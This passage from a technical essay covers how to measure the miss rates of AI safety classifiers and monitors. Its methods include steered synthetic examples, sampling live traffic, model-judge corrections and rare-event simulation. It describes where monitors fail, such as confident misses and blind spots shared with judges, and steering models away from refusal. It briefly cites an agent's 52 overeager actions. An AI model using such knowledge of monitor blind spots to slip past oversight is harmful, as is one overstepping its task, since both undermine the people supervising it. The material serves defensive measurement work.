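One can ask a model for such examples or produce them by activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it writes. The researchers found a direction $v$ that separates faulty answers from good ones, for example by subtracting the average activations of the good answers from those of the faulty ones. They then replaced each activation vector $h$ with $h + \lambda v$, where a larger $\lambda$ pushes the model harder towards the fault.

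Stronger steering usually produced clearer faults, but it also made the text less coherent and the answers more alike. The researchers measured this similarity by how much a file-compression program could shrink the whole set, since repetitive text shrinks more.

They then trained detectors on data in which generated answers replaced all the original faulty ones, and tested them on original answers. Each fault had 28 steered training sets, one for each combination of four steering methods and seven strengths. The table gives the detectors' AUROC.

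| Fault | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples | Steered sets that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | Below 0.836 | 0 of 28 |

Steering beat prompting in 29 of 112 cases. The evidence for its advantage is fairly convincing for unfaithfulness, but for hallucination the best of 28 steering attempts barely beat a single prompted one, which could easily be luck. Neither method worked as well as the original examples. Part of the gap may arise because only the faulty answers in training were generated for the experiment, so the classifier could learn to recognize where an answer came from instead of whether it was faulty.

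This experiment tests synthetic examples as a *substitute* for real ones. Deshpande and colleagues chose that design because adding generated answers to the original ones, even poor ones, gave about the same AUROC as using the original data alone. The method also needed 228 known examples of each fault to find the direction and tune the strength, far more than a developer with ten real incidents has.

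For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, detectors tended to perform worse when a model judge rated their training sets as showing the fault more clearly (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). Including diversity made quality scores only slightly better at predicting performance. For unfaithfulness, a score combining clarity and coherence had a correlation of −0.05 with AUROC. Adding a measure of diversity raised it to between 0.10 and 0.27, which accounts for at most about 7% of the variation between detectors. In a smaller experiment that steered a single layer of the model, the correlation was above 0.6.

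In these text experiments, clarity and coherence changed along with diversity, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of diversity. Beery and colleagues changed one feature of their image simulation at a time and kept the number of images fixed, so the evidence that diversity helps is stronger for images than for text.

### Pairs of real and synthetic test cases

When synthetic examples are used to test a classifier rather than train it, the classifier should fail on them if it would fail on real ones. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) checked this for self-driving cars in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*. They took 90 real street photographs, made synthetic versions of each scene in three ways, and ran three object detectors on all the images. For every object large enough in the picture to be close to the car, they recorded whether the detector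 found it in both the real and synthetic images, in only one, or in neither.

Comparing average miss rates can hide a lot of disagreement, although it would be simpler. Suppose a developer has 100 real harmful requests and writes a synthetic counterpart for each.

| | Synthetic version missed | Synthetic version caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real version missed | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Real version caught | 9 | 81 | 90 |
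| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The classifier misses 10% of requests in both sets, so the synthetic test gives the right overall miss rate. But it doesn't help predict which real requests the classifier will miss, because the classifier misses one in ten real requests whether it missed the synthetic version (1 of 10) or caught it (9 of 90). If the developer fixed all ten synthetic misses, nine of the ten real misses could remain.

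If the classifier had instead missed the same ten requests in both versions, the averages would be identical but the synthetic test would have found every real failure. In general, let $b$ be the number of pairs where the classifier misses only the real version and $c$ the number where it misses only the synthetic one. With $n$ pairs,

$$\text{difference in miss rates} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

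In the table, the difference is zero and the disagreement is 18%. Cheng and colleagues count $b + c$.

Disagreement between the real and synthetic results can matter even to a developer who only wants the average miss rate, because the averages may match only for one mix of cases. Suppose each set has 100 requests, half long and half short. The classifier misses 9 long and 1 short request in the real set, and 1 long and 9 short in the synthetic set, so it misses 10% of each set. If 80% of harmful requests in deployment are long, the real miss rate is $0.8 \times 18\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 14.8\%$, while the estimate from the synthetic set is 5.2%.

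In the driving experiment, the disagreement depended on both the generator and the detector. With the FCOS detector, one set of synthetic images produced 105 to 123 disagreements, depending on image settings such as contrast, and another produced 216 to 231. With SSD300, the same two sets were about equally good (105 to 130 and 107 to 117). A synthetic test that works for one classifier may not work for the classifier that replaces it. Cheng and colleagues don't give the total number of objects alongside these counts, so they can't be converted to percentages.

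The researchers also adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images to reduce disagreement. The best settings produced 3% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst. But they chose the settings and counted the disagreements on the same 90 scenes, so the improvement may not carry over to new scenes.

The method failed when the team asked DALL-E 3, an image generator, to recreate scenes from written descriptions. It couldn't reliably put the right number of cars in the right places, so the team had no matching objects to compare and used average miss rates instead. Text has a similar problem, because a model that rewrites a harmful request may change its length, tone and level of detail at the same time. Closer rewrites make better pairs, but they also resemble the real case more than prompts a model writes from scratch do, so they may overstate how faithful an ordinary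 synthetic test is.

Even so, a company with a few dozen real incidents could use this method. Anthropic could write a synthetic counterpart for each of its 52 overeager actions and check whether auto mode's classifier misses the same ones in both sets. The method can't validate synthetic examples of a harm nobody has seen yet, because every pair starts from a real case.

### A lower measured miss rate and the harm outside the test

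The deer experiment supports the claim that synthetic examples can lower the miss rate on a known rare class, but not the broader claim that they protect against rare events in general. In the earlier formula $M = c\,m + (1-c)\,u$, a successful augmentation experiment shows that $m$, the miss rate on tested kinds, has fallen, but not whether $u$, the miss rate on the others, has changed.

Augmentation can even raise $u$. Beery and colleagues also added simulated coyotes, using wolf models as stand-ins. The classifier got slightly better at recognising coyotes at new sites, but worse at recognising deer everywhere. Deer were still rare in the training data, and this time none were simulated.

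Suppose a safety test has 80% coverage, and new synthetic examples halve the miss rate on the tested kinds from 10% to 5%. If they also raise the miss rate on the other kinds from 30% to 50%, the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 14\%$$

before the change and

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 14\%$$

after it. The test would report a large improvement, but just as much harm would get through. Leaving some known kinds out of the synthetic examples would show whether this is happening.

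### From deer to attackers

There are good reasons to expect the image results to carry over to text. The deer classifier had learned to associate a rare class with a few backgrounds, and the prompt-attack detectors may similarly have learned to associate attacks with a few datasets. Varied examples can weaken such associations in both images and text. Examples generated by a large language model, like the deer built by artists, also draw on knowledge that the developer's few real examples don't contain.

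Beery and colleagues could list and simulate most of what changes between photographs of deer, such as pose and lighting. An attacker, unlike a deer, tries to avoid detection, and can choose what to change and try something else after a refusal. Synthetic text also has less reliable labels than synthetic images. A rendered deer is always a deer, but most of the GPT-3 paraphrases in Redwood's project no longer described an injury.

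The image results are most relevant to harm whose source doesn't adapt to the classifier, such as an AI agent's mistakes or casual misuse. For determined attackers, the results give some reason to think that variety helps, but not how much, because neither Beery and colleagues nor Deshpande and colleagues tested their classifiers against attackers. Redwood did, but it trained on GPT-3's paraphrases and human-written attacks together, so we can't tell how much the paraphrases contributed to the longer attack times. To isolate the effect of synthetic examples, a company could train two classifiers that differ only in those examples, set both to the same false positive rate, and measure how long the same red teamers take to defeat each one.

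## Finding misses in live traffic with few labels

Beery and colleagues could test their classifier on rare deer because other cameras had photographed thousands of them. A company with a deployed safety classifier also has plenty of real data, but the data is unlabelled, and the company's reviewers can read only a tiny part of it. The company has to choose which few thousand exchanges they read.

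### Why reading the flags isn't enough

Reviewers who read only flagged exchanges can measure the classifier's precision but, as the first section explained, not its miss rate.

Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call verification bias, when a test result affects which patients get a definitive diagnosis. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients, and 75 of those 100 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%.

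The true figure is probably much higher, because 360 patients with normal scans never had a biopsy. Let $N$ be the number of cases in a group, $n$ the number that somebody checked and $x$ the number of those that turned out positive, with $f$ for flagged and $u$ for unflagged. The corrected miss rate is

$$\hat m = \frac{N_u\,x_u/n_u}{N_f\,x_f/n_f + N_u\,x_u/n_u}.$$

In the example, this gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan missed 43%.

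The correction works only if the checked cases in each group are a random sample of that group. If doctors ordered the 40 biopsies because those patients had symptoms, 5 in 40 would overstate the cancer rate among the rest. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) develops newer corrections, but these also assume that the choice of whom to check doesn't depend on anything unrecorded. A few cases can also change the corrected miss rate a lot. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the miss rate would be 23%, and with one it would be 13%.

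A random sample of unflagged cases meets the assumption, but the share of harmful cases in it is easily mistaken for the classifier's miss rate. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled conversations between programmers as toxic or non-toxic. Reviewers read a random 4,800 that it had labelled non-toxic and found 4 toxic ones. The researchers call this a false negative rate of 0.083%, but it is the share of *non-toxic labels* that were wrong. The sample came from 122,883 conversations, and the other published error rates imply that the model correctly labelled about 750 of these as toxic. It missed about 100 of roughly 850 toxic conversations, a miss rate of roughly 12%. Allowing for sampling error in the misses, the rate could be from 4% to 26%.

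Random sampling was affordable there because about one conversation in 150 was toxic. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost grows as harm gets rarer. To estimate a miss rate $m$ with standard error $w$ from a random sample of all traffic, reviewers need about

$$N = \frac{m(1-m)}{w^2\,b}$$

labels, where $b$ is the base rate. For a miss rate of 10%, a standard error of five percentage points and a base rate of one in a million, that is 36 million labels.

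### Choosing which cases to label

Two standard methods get more information from each label. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, called strata, samples each one separately and combines the results. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) describes the ideal case, in which a classifier is always right in some strata and always wrong in the others, so one label per stratum gives its exact error rate. Importance sampling instead picks suspicious cases more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate.

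Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), both at Amazon, combine the two in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They designed their four-step method for companies that send out cases for labelling one batch at a time.

1. Divide the cases into strata, for example by the classifier's verdict, its version or a band of scores.
2. Give each stratum labels in proportion to its size.
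3. Within each stratum, draw cases with probability proportional to $s(x)^\alpha$, where $s(x)$ is usually a measure of the classifier's uncertainty and a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the labels more.
4. Have people label these cases, then weight the errors they find.

Let $w_j$ be the share of all cases in stratum $j$, $N_j$ the number of cases in it, $n_j$ the number drawn, and $q_j(x)$ the probability of picking case $x$ on any one draw. The estimated error rate is

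$$\hat\epsilon = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j}\frac{z(x_{jk})}{N_j\,q_j(x_{jk})},$$

where $z$ is 1 if the classifier got the case wrong and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $N_j\,q_j(x_{jk})$ gives each case its importance weight. The estimate is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of being picked, however badly the uncertainty score predicts errors. A bad score only makes the estimate less precise.

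### How many labels the method saves

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six fully labeled datasets, so they could simulate each way of choosing cases hundreds of times and compare the estimates with the true values. They measured efficiency as the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method. Since this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, an efficiency of 9 means that the method needs about a ninth as many labels as random sampling for the same error.

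| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial deployment | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Industrial deployment | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.8% | 750 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
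| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The savings were largest where errors were rarest, which is encouraging for safety classifiers, but they were less certain elsewhere. For credit default, the 1.4 is the best result from eight label budgets. Efficiency across all eight ranged from 0.87 to 1.42 and averaged 1.09, which is hardly better than random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove conditions under which the combination beats each of its parts, but these depend on where the errors are, which a company doesn't know before it has labels.

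The experiments also measured the overall error rate, which is a very poor measure of misses when harm is rare. A company could instead apply the method only to unflagged traffic, where every error is a miss, and combine the result with the number of harmful cases in the flagged traffic.

Even then, the saving might not be enough. Errors were far more common in the industrial dataset, which had about 1,500 in 342,000 cases, than in the first section's invented service, which missed one harmful exchange a day. Reviewers of that service had to read 30 million unflagged exchanges for a 95% chance of finding one miss. A ninefold saving would still leave more than 3 million to read.

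Updating the sampling probabilities as labels come in can help further. In 2020, Marchant and Rubinstein used each batch of labels to choose the next. In one of their tests, where the task was to find about 50 matching pairs of product records among 53,753, random and purely stratified sampling had at least ten times the squared error of methods that favoured likely matches. An adaptive method also did better than Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's on the handwritten digits, with an efficiency of 10.3 at 100 labels and 12.8 at 1,400.

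Pinterest has used importance sampling on live traffic every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. The chance of picking an item is proportional to

$$\text{views} \times (\text{risk score} + \epsilon),$$

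where the small constant $\epsilon$ gives even items with very low scores some chance. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

Favoring items with high risk scores too strongly when sampling made the estimates worse. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times wider again, because a few violating items with low scores then had very large weights.

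### Eight likely misses and two confident ones

A classifier can also give a harmful exchange a score as low as a recipe request's. The following invented example shows why such misses are hard to find.

Suppose a service has ten million unflagged exchanges, ten of which are harmful. Eight of these misses are among the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores, just below the threshold. The other two are among the remaining 9.99 million. Reviewers have read every flagged exchange and found 90 harmful ones, so the classifier missed 10 of 100 harmful exchanges, a true miss rate of 10%.

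The team can label 10,000 more examples, using these two groups as strata. Allocating labels in proportion to size would give the high-scoring group only 10, so the team assigns 2,000 to that group and 8,000 to the rest.

| Group | Exchanges | Misses | Labels | Misses the team expects to find | Each one found stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 8 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 5 |
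| The rest | 9,990,000 | 2 | 8,000 | 0.0016 | 1,249 |

The team will most likely find one or two misses in the first group and none in the second. If it finds two, it will estimate that there are ten misses in total and that the miss rate is 10%. Both figures are correct only by luck, because the team estimates ten misses in the first group, which has eight, and none in the second, which has two.

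By the rule of three, if 8,000 labels turn up no misses in the second group, the group could still contain up to about 3,700. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 98%. Lowering the upper bound to ten misses would take about 3 million labels.

A random sample of 10,000 from all the unflagged traffic would find only 0.01 misses on average, but if it found none, the upper bound on misses would be 3,000. Using the score therefore finds about 160 times as many misses but gives a slightly higher upper bound. That is a good use of labels for a team that wants examples to learn from, but not for one that needs to show that few misses remain.

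The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many repetitions. About once in 600 tries, the team would happen to read one of the two confident misses. That exchange would count as 1,249, and the estimated miss rate would jump to about 93%. These rare overestimates exactly offset the underestimates from the tries that find neither. But the team does this only once, so its estimate will almost certainly leave out the confident misses.

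Some methods deliberately leave out low-scoring examples. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) estimated how well image classifiers recognised rare categories, using up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. They sampled only from the images with the highest scores, and expanded this pool as labelling went on. They acknowledge that this can undersample misses, but found that the gain in the estimates' precision far outweighed the bias. This trade-off is sensible for their measure, which combines precision and recall, and for categories whose members nearly all score highly, but it is a poor one for a safety team, which may care most about the harm that its classifier scores lowest.

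Pinterest's simulation couldn't test for this problem either, because it contained almost no confident misses. Violating items had an average risk score of 0.8, and fewer than one in 5,000 scored below 0.2.

A classifier's score can't guide the search for harmful examples it confidently misses, because it gives those examples low scores. The team needs another signal that can be high even when the classifier's score is low.

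### A second model, user reports and account histories

A second model can flag conversations that the classifier may have missed. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used one to check the safety classifier in Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. The classifier is meant to detect signs of suicide risk and self-injury. The team ran a model judge on 20,000 randomly chosen real conversations, and it flagged 800. The classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 involved a real risk.

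So the second model led to 80 misses for the price of 344 clinician reviews. Even if all 456 conversations that both systems flagged were real cases, the classifier missed at least 15% of the real cases that the judge found. (Ash itself still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80.)

The judge can also miss cases. To check this, clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing its verdicts. They found six real cases, and the judge had flagged all six. With only six cases, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%.

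Ash offered crisis resources in all six cases, so Stamatis and colleagues put the upper bound on the whole system's "false-negative rate" at 0.5%. But they calculate this rate over all 600 conversations. Among people at risk, the system had no failures in six cases, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 39%.

A second model is most useful if its misses are unrelated to the classifier's. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful exchanges. A second model catches 80% of those 90 but only 20% of the 10 the classifier missed, perhaps because both fail on the same disguises. The second model finds 74 harmful exchanges, of which the classifier missed 2, so the classifier's miss rate appears to be 2.7% instead of 10%. Shared weaknesses are a realistic concern, since *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that safety monitors flagged harmful requests more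 often when a model refused them than when it answered them.

User reports don't rely on a model's judgement, but users only file them when they want to complain. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and how common violating content was, and note that people don't report content they were looking for. Reports are therefore least useful for finding misuse. They work better for mistakes by AI agents, such as auto mode's 52 real incidents, because these harm the user.

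Investigating accounts can help find misuse that a classifier missed. If the classifier catches someone asking for weapons advice, reviewers can read that person's other conversations, including those with very low scores. People often try several phrasings, so this could reveal disguised requests that the classifier didn't catch. It won't find people the classifier has never caught.

Misses found through reports and investigations give only a minimum count. They can't be weighted to estimate a total, because the exchanges weren't selected with known probabilities. A company can partly fix this by using the warning signals to define strata. In the invented example, suppose one of the two confident misses came from an account with a flagged exchange, and such accounts produced 5,000 unflagged exchanges. Reading all 5,000 would find that miss and give an exact count of misses in the stratum,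 but it would hardly change the upper bound for the millions of exchanges with no warning signal.

### A judge that is wrong once in a thousand

A model judge could read all ten million unflagged exchanges, which are too many for people to read. Suppose it catches every harmful exchange and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would then flag the classifier's 10 real misses and about 10,000 harmless exchanges. A company that took the judge's labels at face value would conclude that its classifier had missed about 10,000 harmful exchanges and caught 90, a miss rate of 99%.

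When harm is rare, the judge's false positives matter more than its misses. Dobi and colleagues calculate that even for content making up 0.1% of views, a judge with a 0.1% false positive rate is wrong about half the time when it flags a violation. They therefore tune their judge mainly to reduce false positives.

Human mistakes can have the same effect. In the invented example, each label in the low-scoring group stands for 1,249 exchanges, so a reviewer who mistakenly marks one harmless exchange in that group as harmful adds 1,249 misses to the estimate. When Pinterest's figures change unexpectedly, experts recheck the items with the most influence on the estimate.

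The judge is still useful for choosing what people should read. Reviewers who read all 10,010 exchanges it flagged would find all ten misses, including the two confident ones. With the same number of labels guided by the classifier's score, reviewers found one or two. If the judge caught only 90% of the misses, reviewers would still find nine, but they would need to know the judge's recall on the classifier's misses to estimate how many remain. If the only evidence of that recall were six catches out of six, as for Ash, nine confirmed misses would be consistent with a total of 9 to 17. The judge might also do worse on the classifier's misses than on harmful exchanges in general.

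### Correcting the judge's count

When a harm is more common, it can make sense to let the judge do the counting and correct for its errors. The classic correction comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful cases, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The judge flags a share

$$p = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta),$$

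and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate,

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

If a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 2.78% of conversations, the corrected share is $(2.78 - 1)/(90 - 1) = 2\%$.

For a one-in-a-million harm, the formula is correct but useless. The judge above flags 0.1001% of exchanges, and false positives account for 0.1 percentage points of that. To recover the remaining 0.0001 points, the company must know the false-positive rate $f$ to within about one in a million. A standard error that small would require a billion human-labelled harmless exchanges. With 100,000, the standard error would be 100 times the quantity being estimated.

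If the company's estimate of $f$ is slightly too high, the corrected share comes out negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) warns. Some researchers replace a negative result with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). This is reasonable arithmetic, but a safety team could easily mistake the zero for evidence of no harm.

The correction also fails if the judge can't tell harmful cases from harmless ones, because $r - f$ is then close to zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case from their company's food-ordering agent. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people found 23 distinct defects. $p$, $r$ and $f$ were all measured as zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The model judge's written comments had often described such problems, but the company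 had never connected the quality scores to the check.

Even a good judge's error rates may change on new data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors on that model's answers. Applying error rates measured on synthetic conversations to real traffic assumes something similar. Dobi and colleagues instead measure $r$ and $f$ on a random part of each day's real sample.

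### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating $r$ and $f$ separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine a few trusted labels with many predictions from a model. The judge labels a large sample of $N$ cases. People label a smaller random sample of $n$ cases from the same population, which the judge labels too. If $\hat Y$ is the judge's label and $Y$ the human one, the estimate is

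$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - \hat Y_j\right).$$

The first term is the judge's count, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of a million conversations. In a random sample of 1,000 that people also label, the judge flags 32 and the people find 25 harmful. The judge's rate is 0.7 percentage points too high in this sample, and subtracting that from 3% gives an estimate of 2.3% for all the traffic. If the judge and the people disagree about nine of the 1,000, the standard error of this estimate is 0.30 points. The human labels alone would give 2.5% with a standard error of 0.49 points, and the company would need about 2,700 of them to match the precision of the combined estimate.

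Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. With a poor judge, it can still be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the judge, to zero if necessary.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem of very rare harm. If people read 10,000 random exchanges and find nothing harmful, a judge with a 0.1% false positive rate will have wrongly flagged about 10 of them. Chance variation in that number gives the correction a standard error of about 320 per million. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 per million from the human labels alone.

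The method makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions, but the cases that people label and the cases that only the judge labels must come from the same population, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states. The method therefore can't turn synthetic test results into evidence about deployment unless the synthetic cases come from the same population as live traffic.

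Suppose a classifier misses 5% of a million synthetic harmful requests and 20% of real ones, and a perfect judge labels each request as caught or missed. People check the judge's labels on 200 real harmful requests and find no errors, so the correction is zero. The formula then returns the synthetic average, 5%, even though the people checking saw the classifier miss about 40 of the 200 real requests. The correction removes only errors in the judge's labels, not the difference between synthetic and real requests. If the human-checked requests were also synthetic, 5% would be a valid estimate of the miss rate, but only for synthetic requests.

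Synthetic examples can still help train the judge. The method works with any judge, so the estimate remains valid even if those examples are unrealistic, as long as both samples in the formula come from live traffic and people label one of them. Better synthetic examples would make the judge agree with people more often, so the company would need fewer human labels for the same precision.

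## Rare-event simulation: estimating failures too rare to sample

Reviewers can't read enough live traffic to count misses that happen once in millions of exchanges. Developers can always generate more test cases, but a one-in-a-million failure still takes about a million random cases to turn up. Rare-event simulation reduces the number of cases needed. The tester steers the generator towards failures until they are common, then corrects the result to estimate how often they would have happened without the steering.

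### Steering a model towards harmful answers

One way to make the correction is with importance weights. Language models are well suited to this because they give every token an exact probability. If $p$ is the original model and $q$ the steered one, the weight of an answer $y$ is

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_i \frac{p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{q(y_i \mid y_{<i})},$$

where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it.

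Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries, and steering makes every harmful answer 2,000 times more likely. The steered model then gives a harmful answer about once in five tries, or about 100 times in 500. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimated rate without steering is $100/(2{,}000 \times 500)$, or one in 10,000. Without steering, 500 answers would probably include no harmful ones.

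Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often five small safety-trained models gave harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. They steered each model's activations away from refusing. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 unsteered answers per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The unsteered answers also showed that testing each request only once can miss many failures. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries.

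These rates measure how often the model fails, not how often a classifier misses harmful answers. To estimate how often the two fail together, a developer would count only the harmful answers that the classifier doesn't flag.

Steering can also make one kind of failure common while making another too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the harmful answers in the example come in two forms, each with a probability of one in 20,000. Steering raises the first to one in five but lowers the second to one in a million. Almost every run of 500 answers will then contain about 100 of the first form and none of the second, so the estimate will be one in 20,000, half the true rate. Repeated runs will agree closely, which makes the estimate look reliable.

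In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by penalizing the steered model during training for straying too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. Among the events that were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for those with probabilities below one in 10 million, even counting training. But they warn that a tester can't tell from the weights seen so far whether the steered model covers failures the tester hasn't seen.

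### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

Multilevel splitting needs a score that shows how close each case is to failing, but it doesn't need a steered model. A classifier already provides this score, because it lets a harmful prompt through when the prompt's score is low enough. A developer with a generator of harmful prompts could use the method as follows.

1. Generate 1,000 prompts and score them all.
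2. Find the score that separates the lowest 100 from the rest. This is the first level, and a prompt from the generator has about a one in ten chance of reaching it.
3. Discard the other 900 prompts and copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy. Undo any change that raises the score above the level, and accept the others at a rate that keeps each prompt as common, relative to the rest, as the generator would make it.
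5. Find the lowest 100 of the new prompts, and repeat until the level reaches the classifier's threshold.

If $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_6$ are the levels and $L_6$ is the threshold, then

$$\Pr[s \le L_6] = \Pr[s \le L_1] \times \Pr[s \le L_2 \mid s \le L_1] \times \dots \times \Pr[s \le L_6 \mid s \le L_5].$$

Six factors of one in ten give one in a million. No single step has to estimate anything rare.

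With 1,000 independent prompts, the relative variance of each factor (its variance divided by its square) is $(1-0.1)/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. For small errors, the relative variances of multiplied factors add up, so the total for six factors is 0.054 and the relative standard error is $\sqrt{0.054}$, or 23%. Plain sampling has a relative variance of about $1/(np)$ for $n$ prompts and a failure probability $p$. When $p$ is one in a million, plain sampling needs about 18.5 million prompts to reach 0.054, while splitting used 6,000.

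That comparison overstates the advantage of splitting, because the prompts after the first step aren't independent. They descend from 100 survivors, and it can take many changes before a copy no longer resembles its ancestor. Each change needs another call to the classifier. With 10,000 prompts per step and 1,000 changes to each, a one-in-a-million estimate takes about 50 million calls, compared with 185 million for plain sampling at the same ideal precision. The saving grows quickly as failures get rarer. For a one-in-a-billion estimate, splitting takes about 80 million calls and plain sampling about 120 billion.

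The score must also fall gradually as prompts become more similar to the failures. Suppose half of a classifier's misses are prompts in some cipher, and slightly altered versions of them score too high to survive the early steps. The first 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none of these misses, and small changes to ordinary prompts won't produce them. Splitting will then find only the other half, and it may do so consistently from run to run. Tied scores are also a problem, because the one-in-ten steps work only if few prompts have exactly the same score.

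For a safety classifier, the hardest requirement may be that every altered prompt is still harmful. People can't check millions of changes, so a model judge would have to. Suppose the true miss rate is one in a million, but one in 100,000 of the prompts that the judge accepts as harmful is harmless, and the classifier correctly gives these prompts low scores. Because splitting looks for prompts with a "harmful" label and a low score, it would estimate a miss rate of 11 in a million, and ten of every 11 misses it found would be harmless prompts.

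### Failures that ten billion random tests missed

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to neural networks in cases where failures were easy to check. One network predicted from six numbers whether two cars would collide. Formal proofs had already established that 172 of its 500 properties could be violated and the other 328 could not.

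The team used 10,000 samples per level, set each level to be a tenth as likely as the one before, and made 1,000 changes to each sample. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that could be violated and none of the other 328. Random sampling, with ten billion inputs per property, found no violations for 8 of the 172. By the rule of three, the violations of those eight properties probably had probabilities below 3 in 10 billion. Splitting typically took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for random sampling.

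The team then tested image classifiers by estimating what share of small changes to a photograph would change its label. On a network with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

It also revealed a side effect of training a classifier of handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Resistance to changes of up to 0.2 improved as well, but resistance to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. A test limited to the changes used in training would have shown only the improvement.

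In that experiment, the team stopped measuring at a probability of $e^{-250}$, or roughly one in $10^{109}$. Random changes would never produce a failure that rare, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Webb and colleagues say that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the share of inputs that fail.

### Searching for rare outputs or extrapolating to them

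A language model's inputs are words, so testers can't alter them as smoothly as they can alter pixels. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of the problem. They generated random text from eight recipes, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a small model would choose a particular next token. They knew the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, from about 4.3 billion samples per recipe. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 calls to the model.

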